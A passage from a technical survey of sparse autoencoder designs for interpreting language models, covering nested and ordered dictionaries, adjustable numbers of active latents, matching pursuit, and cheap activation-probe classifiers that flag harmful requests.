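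The benchmark also revealed a training problem specific to nesting. The usual auxiliary loss revives inactive latents by training them to reconstruct the error left by the full dictionary. This is the wrong target for the first 128 latents, because the first prefix alone leaves a much larger error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead calculated a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix and applied it only to the inactive latents that the prefix adds. This reduced the number of inactive latents and improved the SAEs, especially at low active counts, but some inactive latents remained.

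These results also depend on choices that nobody can check against a real model, such as the number of features and the strength of their correlations. Every feature in the data also has a fixed direction. The benchmark is therefore intended as a minimum test. An SAE design that fails it is unlikely to do better on real activations, but passing is much weaker evidence that a design will work on them.

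### When specific latents disappear

Hedging and absorption both affect a general latent. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked when an SAE should have separate latents for specific features at all. Their example is a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as children. Each child's activation is v + αrᵢ, where v is a direction the whole family shares and rᵢ is a direction specific to that child. All these directions are perpendicular, and α determines how distinct the children are. The objective is squared error plus a penalty of λ for each active latent.

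Suppose k children are present at once. Two simple codes are possible:

- One latent per child reconstructs the activation exactly and costs λk.
- A single latent for v leaves an error of α²k and costs λ.

The single latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 for two children and 0.33 for four. Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but it is almost the opposite of the absorption discussed so far, because here the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear.

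For a nested SAE, they assume that the smallest prefix forces the first latent to be exactly v. The only remaining choice is whether to add a latent for each child's own direction. Adding one reduces the error by α² but adds a penalty of λ, so the threshold drops to α², or 0.25 in the example. A nested SAE would then stop recording individual children at a lower sparsity penalty than an ordinary one. This doesn't conflict with Bussmann and colleagues' finding of less absorption, because they measured gaps in general latents.

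The assumption about the first latent is doubtful. In Zhang and colleagues' own model, the average activation contains some of every child's direction as well as v. The first latent is therefore pure only if a further condition holds, such as suitable centring of the data, and hedging occurs when it does not.

Their evidence is also less direct than it appears from some of the headline numbers. The formula predicted the threshold to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings, but this check only compared the two codes on sampled data. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs, the switch occurred about where predicted in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160M, their preregistered test gave a correlation of +0.41, although the theory predicted a negative one. They traced this to an effect of family size and developed a different score, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the family's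 shared direction and its members' directions. On new families, the revised score gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. These were ordinary TopK SAEs, so the results support the general idea but not the lower threshold for nested SAEs.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that hedging can't explain their results, but the evidence they give doesn't rule it out. They cite a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, hedging shifted the encoder and decoder together, so a hedged latent would also have a high similarity.

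### Does an early error spread?

The directions in the first group contribute to every reconstruction. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes mistakes in early latents especially harmful. If a direction in the first of five groups captures variation with no relevant meaning, all five prefixes include it, whereas only one would if it were in the last group.

They formalize this by comparing the space spanned by each prefix with an ideal space that contains only meaningful directions. Each irrelevant direction adds at least 2 to the total mismatch for every prefix that includes it. With five groups, it therefore adds at least 10 if it is in the first group and at least 2 if it is in the last. The proof uses a simplified linear model with perpendicular directions and no sparse codes.

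This is partly because the total counts the same mistake up to five times. When Zhao and colleagues count each mistake once, they prove only that their design's error is no greater than a nested SAE's for the same number of mistakes. They don't show that nested SAEs make more mistakes. In the toy case, later latents can also partly correct an early error. The child latent adds less of c on "Lily" to offset what the parent already supplies, but the error on "she" remains.

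Zhao and colleagues instead train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Bussmann and colleagues used a similar arrangement to test for shared components, but Zhao and colleagues train both SAEs together and use the second to build a hierarchy. For example, the directions for "truck" and "jeep" can both activate a second-level latent for "vehicle". The first SAE doesn't have to reconstruct anything from just a few general latents, so it avoids the hedging caused by short prefixes. It can still hedge if its dictionary is too small.

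Zhao and colleagues compared the designs on three models that process images and text, with four image collections each. They measured whether latents under the same parent responded to similar images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their design had the highest average in all 12 combinations of model and image collection. On ImageNet, it scored 0.78, 0.78 and 0.90 for the three models, compared with 0.58, 0.69 and 0.75 for nested SAEs.

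They also adjusted groups of latents to make one model mention a concept or stop mentioning it. Adding a concept succeeded 71% of the time with their groups and 41% with matched groups from a nested SAE. Removing one succeeded 40% of the time with their groups and 24% with the nested SAE's. But the best single latent from their first-level SAE succeeded 60% of the time at adding a concept and 34% at removing one, so much of the advantage over nested SAEs doesn't come from the grouping.

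The second SAE in this design summarizes directions in the dictionary rather than individual inputs, and it isn't trained to reconstruct an activation by itself. An analyst can use it to sort active latents into broader categories, but not as a coarser replacement for the first-level SAE, which must still be run in full to find out which latents are active.

### Making the order repeatable

A label attached to a latent's position is only useful in another training run if something similar appears at that position. In a standard nested SAE, latents within a group can swap places without changing any loss. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) tried to make positions consistent across runs with ordered SAEs, which apply nested dropout so that a prefix can end at any latent.

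They measure stability by pairing up the latents of two SAEs as well as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the paired directions. They also measure orderedness, which is the rank correlation between the positions of the paired latents, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table shows results on artificial data with 100 known directions, some much more common than others. The first column compares pairs of training runs, and the next two compare each SAE with the true directions, which are ordered by frequency.

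| Design | Stability between runs | Match to true directions | Match to true order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Nested, fixed widths | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Nested, random widths | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The low error surprised the researchers, because a stricter ordering should make reconstruction harder. In a second artificial test, ordered SAEs did have higher error than the baselines. They kept a better order than the baselines but were only about as stable.

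Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that, if each input has only one possible sparse code, the best ordered SAE recovers the true directions in order of frequency. This can't be true in general. Suppose there are two true directions 20 degrees apart, each input is one of them with equal probability, and the SAE may use one latent per input. If training weights prefixes of one and two latents equally, the true dictionary has an error of 0.5 with one latent and 0 with two, for an average of 0.25. A single latent halfway between the directions has an error of about 0.03 at both lengths. The blend therefore has the lower ordered loss, much as it does in hedging.

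On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents and nine training runs per design, orderedness was almost 0.8 for ordered SAEs and about 0.5 for nested ones with fixed widths. Within the first 128 latents of the fixed-width design, which form a single group, orderedness was close to zero. Average stability was lower for ordered SAEs than for either nested design. Over short prefixes, ordered SAEs were more stable than nested ones with random widths, but they lost this advantage somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. They also took more computation to train and had slightly higher reconstruction error, so the researchers compared versions with similar error.

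Latents can still move a lot at an orderedness of 0.8. The formula for rank correlation gives a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about 750 positions in a dictionary of 4,096, compared with about 1,180 at 0.5 and 1,670 for a random order. The score also counts pairs whose directions barely match, so a latent may not reappear at all. If it does, an analyst could expect to find it in roughly the same part of the dictionary.

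Another approach is to preserve a small set of latents instead of ordering all of them. Martin-Linares and Ling, in *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a retitled version of *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this in repeated cycles:

1. Train a nested SAE in which a core of latents takes part in every prefix.
2. Score each latent in the smallest reconstruction by multiplying its strength by the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to its direction.
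3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Copy and freeze the encoder directions of these latents, then restart everything else from random values.

After seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents were in the core in both of the last two cycles. A core of 197 random directions almost stopped firing during training, while the distilled core stayed in use. New SAEs built around the distilled core matched or outperformed standard nested SAEs on several *SAEBench* measures, particularly absorption and RAVEL.

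This is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem. Each cycle starts with the previous core's encoder directions, so a direction's survival shows that it remains useful, not that a fresh training run would find it again. The thresholds and decoder directions can also change between cycles, so the same core latent may fire more or less often and add something different to the reconstruction.

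The method also has drawbacks. Finding a core takes several full training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling used 320 active latents because they found little carry-over between cycles with 20 to 80, and training could collapse at 640. Automated interpretability scores also fell sharply in the new SAEs with the fewest active latents. In the main version, core latents don't count towards the sparsity limit, so a reader may have to examine more latents.

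### What a latent's position tells a reader

In a standard nested SAE, the order of latents within a group has no meaning, so latent 5 is not more general or more important than latent 100 if both are in the first group. Membership of an early group is reasonable evidence that a latent is common and reduces reconstruction error a lot, but the model may hardly rely on that latent, so the distillation method needs a separate score based on next-token loss. The order of the groups also doesn't identify parents and children, because an early latent for punctuation and a late one for "Lily" may be unrelated.

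The earliest latents are also the most exposed to hedging, so a broad label such as "female word" may accurately describe when a latent fires but be misleading about its direction. Steering a model with that latent may also push it towards particular names that were common in the SAE's training data.

A late latent could be specific and rare, or it could be poorly trained. In ordered SAEs, the last latents change little from their starting values and match poorly between runs. An analyst who finds an interesting late latent should check whether a second training run produces it too.

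One test of an early latent compares how strongly it fires on inputs with and without a suspected child feature. Hedging should make it fire more strongly when the child is present, and absorption should make it fire weakly or not at all. Equal strengths are harder to interpret because the two distortions can cancel out in the encoder while the decoder direction remains mixed.

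## Changing the number of active latents after training

A user can shorten a nested dictionary by deleting its later latents for every input, or keep the whole dictionary and change how many latents may fire on each input. With a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE), the second option means changing one number after training, such as from 64 to 20. The SAE then keeps only the 20 strongest of the 64 latents it would have kept, and their strengths don't change. However, it was trained only to reconstruct activations using exactly 64 latents.

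### Below and above the training count

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI varied the number of active latents after training. Reconstruction error kept falling as they raised the number towards the training value k, so the code was progressive up to k. Error fell slightly further just above k and then rose substantially, a rise they describe as a sort of overfitting to k. The language model's predictions worsened less than the reconstruction did.

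An SAE with a plain ReLU and a sparsity penalty avoids this rise because raising the limit has no effect once the code includes every latent with a positive strength. Gao and colleagues also found that training such an SAE with a weak penalty and then reducing the number of active latents sometimes worked better than training it with a strong penalty.

Using fewer than k active latents can also cause trouble. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained with 128 active latents on Gemma-2-2B performed badly with fewer. Part of the reason seems to be that many latents then fire on fewer than one token in 100,000. All the SAEs had similar numbers of these rarely firing latents at 128 active latents, but the number grew quickly when the researchers cut ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs to 64 or 32. A latent that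 usually ranks between 33rd and 128th on its inputs hardly ever gets into the top 32, so lowering the active count also shrinks the dictionary in practice.

### Why one more latent can add error

Adding a latent can make a reconstruction worse. Suppose two latents have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length one, and the input is (1, 0.4). If the encoder sets each latent's strength to the inner product of the input with that latent's direction, the strengths are 1 and 0.92. The first latent alone reconstructs (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.16. Adding the second gives (1.552, 0.736), with a squared error of 0.418.

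The two directions overlap, so the second latent repeats part of what the first already supplied. Fitting the second latent to only the remainder, (0, 0.4), would give it a strength of 0.32 and reduce the error to 0.058. The table compares four ways of setting the strengths for this input.

| How the strengths are set | Strengths | Error with one latent | Error with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products with the input | 1, 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.418 |
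| Second latent fitted to the remainder | 1, 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| Lowest error with two latents | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lowest sum of the two errors | 0.88, 0.39 | 0.174 | 0.021 |

Training with k = 1 does nothing to steer the encoder away from the first row. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) points out that latents outside the top k receive no signal from the reconstruction error, so training leaves their strengths unconstrained. A user who later raises k adds latents whose strengths were never fitted to the sum. This matters because a dictionary with many more latents than input dimensions must contain directions that overlap. If all the directions were perpendicular, the inner products would already be the right strengths.

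The third row has the opposite problem. An encoder trained with k = 2 can reconstruct the input exactly, but only by giving the first latent a strength of 0.7, which is too low when that latent is the only one active. Adding the second latent still reduces the error, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments with fewer than k active latents, but the error with one latent is 0.25, and a better strength would lower it to 0.16.

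### Training at more than one count

The simplest remedy is to train at two counts. Gao and colleagues' Multi-TopK loss is

L(k) + L(4k)/8

where L(k) is the reconstruction error with k active latents. With k = 32, training therefore also checks the sum of the top 128 latents, at an eighth of the weight. This was enough to make the code progressive at every count, including counts far above k. The price was slightly worse reconstruction at k itself. The last row of the table shows why some price is likely: the strengths that do best over both counts are not quite the best for either.

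Balagansky and colleagues take this further in a method they call HierarchicalTopK, which can apply a loss at every count up to a maximum K. For an input x, the program sorts the active latents by strength and adds them one at a time:

x̂ⱼ = b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ, summed over the j strongest latents

L = average of ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖², over j in J

where zᵢ is a latent's strength, dᵢ its direction, and J the set of counts that have a loss. With J = {1, 2, …, 128}, the reconstruction has to be good after one latent, after two, and so on. The program gets all 128 reconstructions from a single running total, so it doesn't need 128 passes through the decoder. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an ordinary TopK SAE with the same software optimizations.

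The researchers trained one such SAE, with 65,536 latents and K = 128, on a billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. They compared it with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128 active latents, and with several JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a firing threshold for each latent. The single SAE's FVU was no higher than the separate SAEs' at every count up to 128. It also kept many more latents in use when cut to 32.

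Training with losses only at 1, 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 128 active latents gave results indistinguishable from training with a loss at every count. Reconstruction below 128 was clearly worse when the losses were only at 1, 64 and 128. Matryoshka embeddings showed the same pattern at untrained lengths.

The advantage disappears above 128 active latents. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE kept improving between 128 and 512, probably because the number of active latents varies between inputs during its training. The version of HierarchicalTopK with only three losses also did better above 128 than the version with 128 losses. K should therefore be at least the highest number of active latents anyone will need, since losses at lower numbers don't train an SAE to use more.

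Balagansky and colleagues measured interpretability with the automated detection test. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower when trained with 128 active latents than with 32, while the HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same at both counts. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one language model, and uninteresting latents have scored highly on this kind of test before.

### A Matryoshka SAE that nests over active count

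The Matryoshka SAEs of the last two sections nest by width, so latent 5,000 is never in the first group, however strongly it fires. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) also calls its method a Matryoshka SAE, but that method nests by the number of active latents. It applies TopK several times to the same encoder output, doubling k each time up to the size of the dictionary. The top 2 latents are among the top 4, which are among the top 8, but any latent in the dictionary can be in the top 2. The method is therefore much closer to HierarchicalTopK with losses at powers of two, and it doesn't give an analyst a smaller dictionary to label.

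The loss is a weighted sum of the errors at each k. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried equal weights and larger weights for smaller k. Their implementation runs the decoder once for each k. HierarchicalTopK avoids this overhead by keeping a running total.

They trained the SAEs on embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one shared space. When they added latents in order of strength, reconstruction kept improving over the whole range, whereas TopK SAEs trained with 32 and 64 active latents levelled off soon after those counts. The TopK SAE trained with 32 was still slightly better at the smallest counts. Gao and colleagues had found that reconstruction got worse past the training k instead of levelling off. Jacquier and colleagues, who also used CLIP embeddings, found the same, especially for SAEs with a large training k. The damage from exceeding k therefore seems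 to vary a lot with the setup.

The paper's headline figures are for the SAE with only ReLU and no limit on the number of active latents. With weights that favour small k, 83% of the latents are zero on average, and the FVU is 0.007. Because the dictionary has 6,144 latents, about 1,050 are still active on each image, more than the 768 entries of the embedding. An accurate reconstruction from that many latents is not much of an achievement, so the progressive curve is better evidence for the method. Few of the latents have simple labels. An automatic procedure that matches latents to words found about 140 valid concepts in this SAE.

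### Choosing latents one at a time

All of these methods compute every strength in one step and rely on training to make the strengths add up at several counts. Matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s, instead recomputes what is missing before it adds each latent. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built it into an SAE whose encoder and decoder share one set of directions, all of length one:

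1. Subtract the decoder's offset from the input. The result is the first remainder.
2. Take the inner product of the remainder with every direction in the dictionary, and pick the latent with the largest.
3. Use that inner product as the latent's strength, and add its contribution to the reconstruction.
4. Subtract the same contribution from the remainder, and go back to step 2.

On the two-latent example, this produces the second row of the table. Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the strength it adds. In the example, a step that adds a strength of 0.32 lowers the squared error from 0.16 to 0.16 − 0.32² ≈ 0.058. A square can't be negative, so the error never rises, for any dictionary and any number of steps. The TopK methods depend on training for this property and can lose it when the number of active latents is outside the range their losses covered.

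Although the error is guaranteed never to rise, it can stop falling before it reaches zero. In the example, the remainder after two steps is (−0.192, 0.144). Its inner product with the first direction is negative and with the second is zero, so further steps change nothing. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.5 would have reconstructed the input exactly, but the greedy algorithm set the first strength to 1 at the start and can't lower it.

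A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), measured how reconstruction changes with the number of active latents, using embeddings from image models such as DINOv2. Only matching pursuit improved with every added latent in all the settings tested. TopK SAEs sometimes got worse when the number differed from the one used in training, and ReLU SAEs levelled off. With the same number of active latents, matching pursuit also explained more variance than the other designs on all four image models.

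The order in which latents are selected can also be informative. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the latents chosen in the first steps tended to look like whole digits, and later ones like single pen strokes. Stopping early therefore gives a rough version of the digit, like a partly loaded progressive image.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* also repeated an artificial test from earlier work on width-nested SAEs, in which 20 features form a tree. Ordinary SAEs showed feature absorption. The width-nested SAE sometimes avoided it, but then its directions for sibling features pointed partly away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered the true directions when siblings were unrelated or moderately similar. When siblings were very similar, it picked one child per parent and missed the rest. Evidence from language models is still preliminary.

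The main drawback of matching pursuit is its speed. A TopK encoder compares the input with the dictionary once, while matching pursuit compares a remainder with the whole dictionary at every step. A code of 32 latents therefore takes about 32 times as many comparisons, and the steps have to run one after another. However, stopping at 8 latents instead of 32 cuts matching pursuit's computation to a quarter, whereas lowering k in a TopK SAE saves almost no computation in the encoder.

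Strengths also become harder to compare between inputs, because a latent's strength depends on any latents chosen before it. If two inputs contain the same feature to the same degree, its latent could still have different strengths because an overlapping latent was chosen first in only one of them.

### A batch rule that becomes a threshold

Some SAEs use different selection rules during and after training, even when the budget stays the same. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda replaced the limit for each input with a limit for a whole batch. With 4,096 inputs in a batch and k = 32, training keeps the 131,072 largest strengths across the batch, so one input may get 5 latents and another 80.

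This rule is awkward in use, because whether a latent fires on one input would depend on which other inputs happen to be in the batch. After training, the researchers therefore switch to a fixed threshold:

θ = average over batches of the smallest strength that survived

After training, a latent fires whenever its strength exceeds the threshold θ. In the BatchTopK SAE, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the start-of-text marker, which contains little information. With the same average number of active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B.

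Balagansky and colleagues measured how changing the rule for selecting active latents affects three SAEs at an active count of 64. An ordinary TopK SAE explained 85.8% of the variance with its own rule and 85.1% with a threshold set to give the same average count. BatchTopK explained 0.13 percentage points more variance with the threshold than with a limit for each input. HierarchicalTopK hardly changed. These differences are all much smaller than the effect of a badly mismatched count.

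Gao and colleagues found that when fewer than k latents were active, where k is the number used in training, a TopK SAE reconstructed equally well whether a fixed limit or a threshold selected them. Above k, the threshold gave worse reconstructions. An SAE trained with Multi-TopK did almost equally well with either rule, so a user can decide after training whether the number of active latents is fixed or varies between inputs.

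A fixed threshold only approximates the intended average number of active latents. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) lists the actual counts for BatchTopK SAEs. On CLIP embeddings they were too high, for example 153 for a target of 140. On Gemma-2-2B they were slightly too low, at 151 for a target of 160. The CLIP SAEs were trained on one image collection and tested on another, which may be why more latents passed the threshold. An overshoot of 9% makes a method's reconstruction look better than it should when a paper compares methods by their targets instead of their actual counts.

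The threshold can serve as the adjustable setting, since raising it reduces the number of active latents. But it doesn't guarantee a maximum number per token. An analyst who can read only ten latents per token still needs a per-token limit, or has to accept that some tokens will have more than ten.

### Softer limits

Jacquier and colleagues keep the TopK rule and add a penalty that acts before selection. They tested two penalties separately, on embeddings from three image models with k set to 32, 64 or 128.

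The off-support penalty is the sum of the strengths that TopK will discard, so it pushes them towards zero. The ratio penalty applies to all the strengths, kept or discarded. It divides their sum by the square root of the sum of their squares. The square of this ratio is roughly how many latents matter. For example, four equal strengths give 4, while strengths of 3 and 1 give 1.6. Lowering the ratio concentrates the code in a few strong latents.

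| Active count in use | Plain TopK | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the training k | Baseline | About the same | Lower error, especially after deep cuts |
| Above the training k | Error rises | Error stays flat | Error stays flat |

A flat curve above k means that the extra latents do no harm, but not that they help. The off-support penalty shrinks the strengths that a higher count would add, so the extra latents contribute little. Multi-TopK is the better choice for someone who wants a longer code to contain more information.

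The ratio penalty clearly helps with shorter codes. The researchers trained a classifier to predict each image's class from only its strongest latents, and averaged the accuracy over budgets of 1 to 32 latents. With the penalty, this average rose from 0.60 to 0.73 for CLIP at k = 64, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 for another image model. At the largest budget, 32 latents, the two accuracies for CLIP were close, at 80.9% and 81.5%, so the penalty mostly concentrates useful information in the strongest latents.

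Neither penalty seems to worsen reconstruction at the number of active latents used in training, though the researchers chose penalty strengths to avoid this. Both penalties also made latents more selective in nearly every setting, as measured by the similarity of the images that activate each latent. The off-support penalty improved selectivity more than the ratio penalty did, but helped less with truncation. Published work doesn't include a comparable test of either penalty on a language model.

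### Budgets that depend on the input

BatchTopK gives inputs different numbers of active latents only because it applies one threshold to all of them. Stępień and colleagues object that an input with several strongly active latents may not need a long description, since those latents may be redundant. Their method, SoftSAE, uses a small network to predict the count from the activation. Selecting exactly the top k either keeps or drops each latent, which gives this network no gradient to learn from. During training, SoftSAE therefore gives every latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the predicted count. A penalty keeps the average count near a target.

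With soft weights, the SAE can store information in latents whose weights are so small that they effectively don't count toward the limit. In the last phase of training, the researchers therefore freeze the count predictor and switch to the ordinary hard selection used after training, which gives the SAE some time to adapt to it.

The predicted counts look sensible. Images of a single bird against a plain background got low counts, and images with several objects or written text got high ones. But the predictions also depend on things that have little to do with content. Covering part of a busy image with a black rectangle lowered the count less than blurring that part or filling it in with background, apparently because the predictor treated the rectangle's sharp edges as information.

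The gains so far are modest. The table shows results on Gemma-2-2B with a target of 80 active latents. A lower absorption rate is better.

| Design | Actual count | Variance explained | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80.0 | 88.2% | 0.159 |
| BatchTopK | 75.6 | 88.2% | 0.116 |
| SoftSAE | 74.4 | 87.4% | 0.093 |
| Matryoshka | 75.0 | 86.9% | 0.015 |

SoftSAE also took about 6 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for the others. It varies the level of detail between inputs, but its average budget is set for training, so users can't adjust it afterward.

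*AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a simpler predictor. A linear probe scores the complexity of the text from the activation, and a fixed formula converts the score into a number of active latents, with more for complex text. This takes a single training run, but it assumes that complex text needs more latents, which may not be true. A short, plain sentence about a rare and dangerous subject could need a longer readout than a convoluted sentence about gardening.

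### Good reconstructions from the wrong latents

Most of the failures so far have been poor reconstruction. Another failure is that an SAE can reconstruct well with few active latents because its latents have stopped corresponding to single features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this in *Sparse but Wrong* by training SAEs with the wrong number of active latents.

In one experiment, an SAE with 50 latents learned from artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on an average input. With 11 active latents, the SAE learned the true features. With 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features. With 18, some latents were mixed, but many were still correct.

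Mixing features lowers the error. The SAE trained with 5 active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while a perfect dictionary of the true features, also limited to 5 active latents, had an error of 4.88. This is feature hedging again, but caused by too few active latents rather than too narrow a dictionary. In a smaller test, an SAE started at the correct solution with its number of active latents set slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved it away from that solution.

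When the number of active latents is too low, latents mix in a positive amount of features that tend to occur with the one they represent, and a negative amount of features that tend not to. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent with a negative Harry Potter component. Negative correlations like this are common throughout language, so the problem could affect nearly every latent.

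This result separates omissions from wrong labels, which an error curve combines. When the perfect dictionary is limited to 5 latents, it leaves out more than half of what is present, but each latent it lists still matches its label. The SAE trained at 5 latents leaves out less but has wrong labels, and a researcher comparing the two by FVU would choose it. To get a short and trustworthy list, it may be better to train with a suitable number of active latents and reduce that number afterwards, despite the higher error.

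A suitable number of active latents seems to be higher than most people use. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small groups of latents identified labelled properties best when around 200 latents were active. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active. The right number may differ between latents, since some appeared to be cleaner at 750 than at 200 while others had become mixed.

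The best number of active latents also depends on what is being measured. Gao and colleagues found that raising the number made latents harder to explain as simple patterns of tokens but better at identifying known properties, and it narrowed each latent's effect on the model's output. These benefits reversed at 512 active latents in GPT-2 small, whose activations have only 768 entries. Balagansky and colleagues found that TopK latents are easier to describe with 32 active than with 128, which is compatible with 200 being best for probing because ease of description and probing are different measures.

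This result suggests that training at many counts at once could encourage the same mixing. In HierarchicalTopK with K = 128, every loss is at a count below 200, and one is computed with a single latent reconstructing the whole activation. The low FVU at small counts might be partly a sign of mixing. The detection test wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because it checks when a latent fires and not what its direction contains. Testing HierarchicalTopK on data with known features would be the obvious way to find out, but nobody seems to have done it.

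If a designer changes the number of active latents during training, the starting number matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started one SAE at 20 active latents and another at 2, then moved both gradually to the correct 11. The SAE that started at 20 learned the true features, but the one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

### Latents near the cut-off

A latent with the right meaning may still fire unreliably. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three numbers of active latents, and looked at rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

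| Active count in training | Rare latents that survive a paraphrase | Inputs with a near-tie at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

Width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as the number of active latents rose, so here too reconstruction error is a misleading guide. The cause seems to be crowding near the cut-off, where active and inactive latents can have such similar scores that a small change of wording swaps them. After a paraphrase, 94% of the active latents closest to the cut-off became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

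Some of these losses are legitimate, since a rare latent may represent a particular word that the paraphrase replaced. This would explain why the losses grow with the number of active latents only if higher counts also activate more latents of this kind. The SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens, far fewer than most of the SAEs in this section, so the exact percentages may not hold for SAEs trained on more.

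Each SAE in this experiment was trained with its own number of active latents, so the results don't show what happens when a user moves the cut-off afterwards. Reducing the number from 128 to 32 would probably put the cut-off where scores are further apart, which should make the shorter list more stable. Raising it would do the reverse. In either case, the last few latents on the list are the least reliable, and an analyst could report each latent's distance from the cut-off along with its strength.

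Huang and colleagues also partly remedied the problem during training by penalizing the SAE when a latent that was active on the original text falls below its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On texts not used to design the method, this raised the survival rate of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points and changed reconstruction little.

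## Safety monitors with adjustable compute

An analyst can choose which SAE readouts to study, but a safety monitor has to check every request a model receives. Nearly all of those requests are harmless, so most of the monitor's compute goes to them. Here the detail budget is the amount of compute the monitor can use.

### Why reading every request is expensive

A second language model can monitor the first, but it has to process every conversation again. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check requests sent to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, according to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor as capable as the model it guards could double the cost.

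A probe avoids most of this computation because it uses activations the model has already produced. A linear probe on one layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B has 5,377 parameters, while Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, has about 8 billion.

Probes tend to make more mistakes than large language models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes to recognize conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If every alarm blocked a request, a 1% false alarm rate would block 10,000 of every million harmless requests. If an alarm only triggers a more careful check, false alarms waste some compute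 but don't affect users, so the operator can use a looser threshold.

### A classifier that grows one term at a time

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a monitor that can do more or less work on the same activation. They call it a truncated polynomial classifier. It starts with an ordinary linear probe:

s = w₀ + w · z

Here z is the activation averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, w holds one weight for each entry of z, and w₀ is an offset. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the score s into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

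The weight a linear probe gives an entry does not depend on the other entries. Suppose harmful prompts have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum separates the two groups, but the product of the two entries, z₁z₂, does, since it is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The polynomial's second term adds weighted products of pairs of entries, its third term adds weighted products of three entries, and so on.

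Giving every product its own weight would take far too many parameters. Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, which makes about 29 million weights for pairs and 155 billion for triples. Oldfield and colleagues therefore use a low-rank form:

s = w₀ + w · z + Σ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ, summed over k = 2, …, n and r = 1, …, R

Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction and each λₖᵣ is a learned weight. Raising a dot product to the power k multiplies entries together in groups of k. In the example above, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) with weights ¼ and −¼ give exactly z₁z₂. With R = 64, each term after the first has 344,128 parameters. A classifier with five terms has 1.38 million, which is 257 times as many as the linear probe but still very few compared with a language model.

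Training adds one term at a time:

1. Train the linear probe and freeze its weights.
2. Add the second term and train only its parameters, so that the sum of the two terms classifies prompts as well as possible.
3. Freeze the second term, add the third, and continue in the same way up to the fifth.

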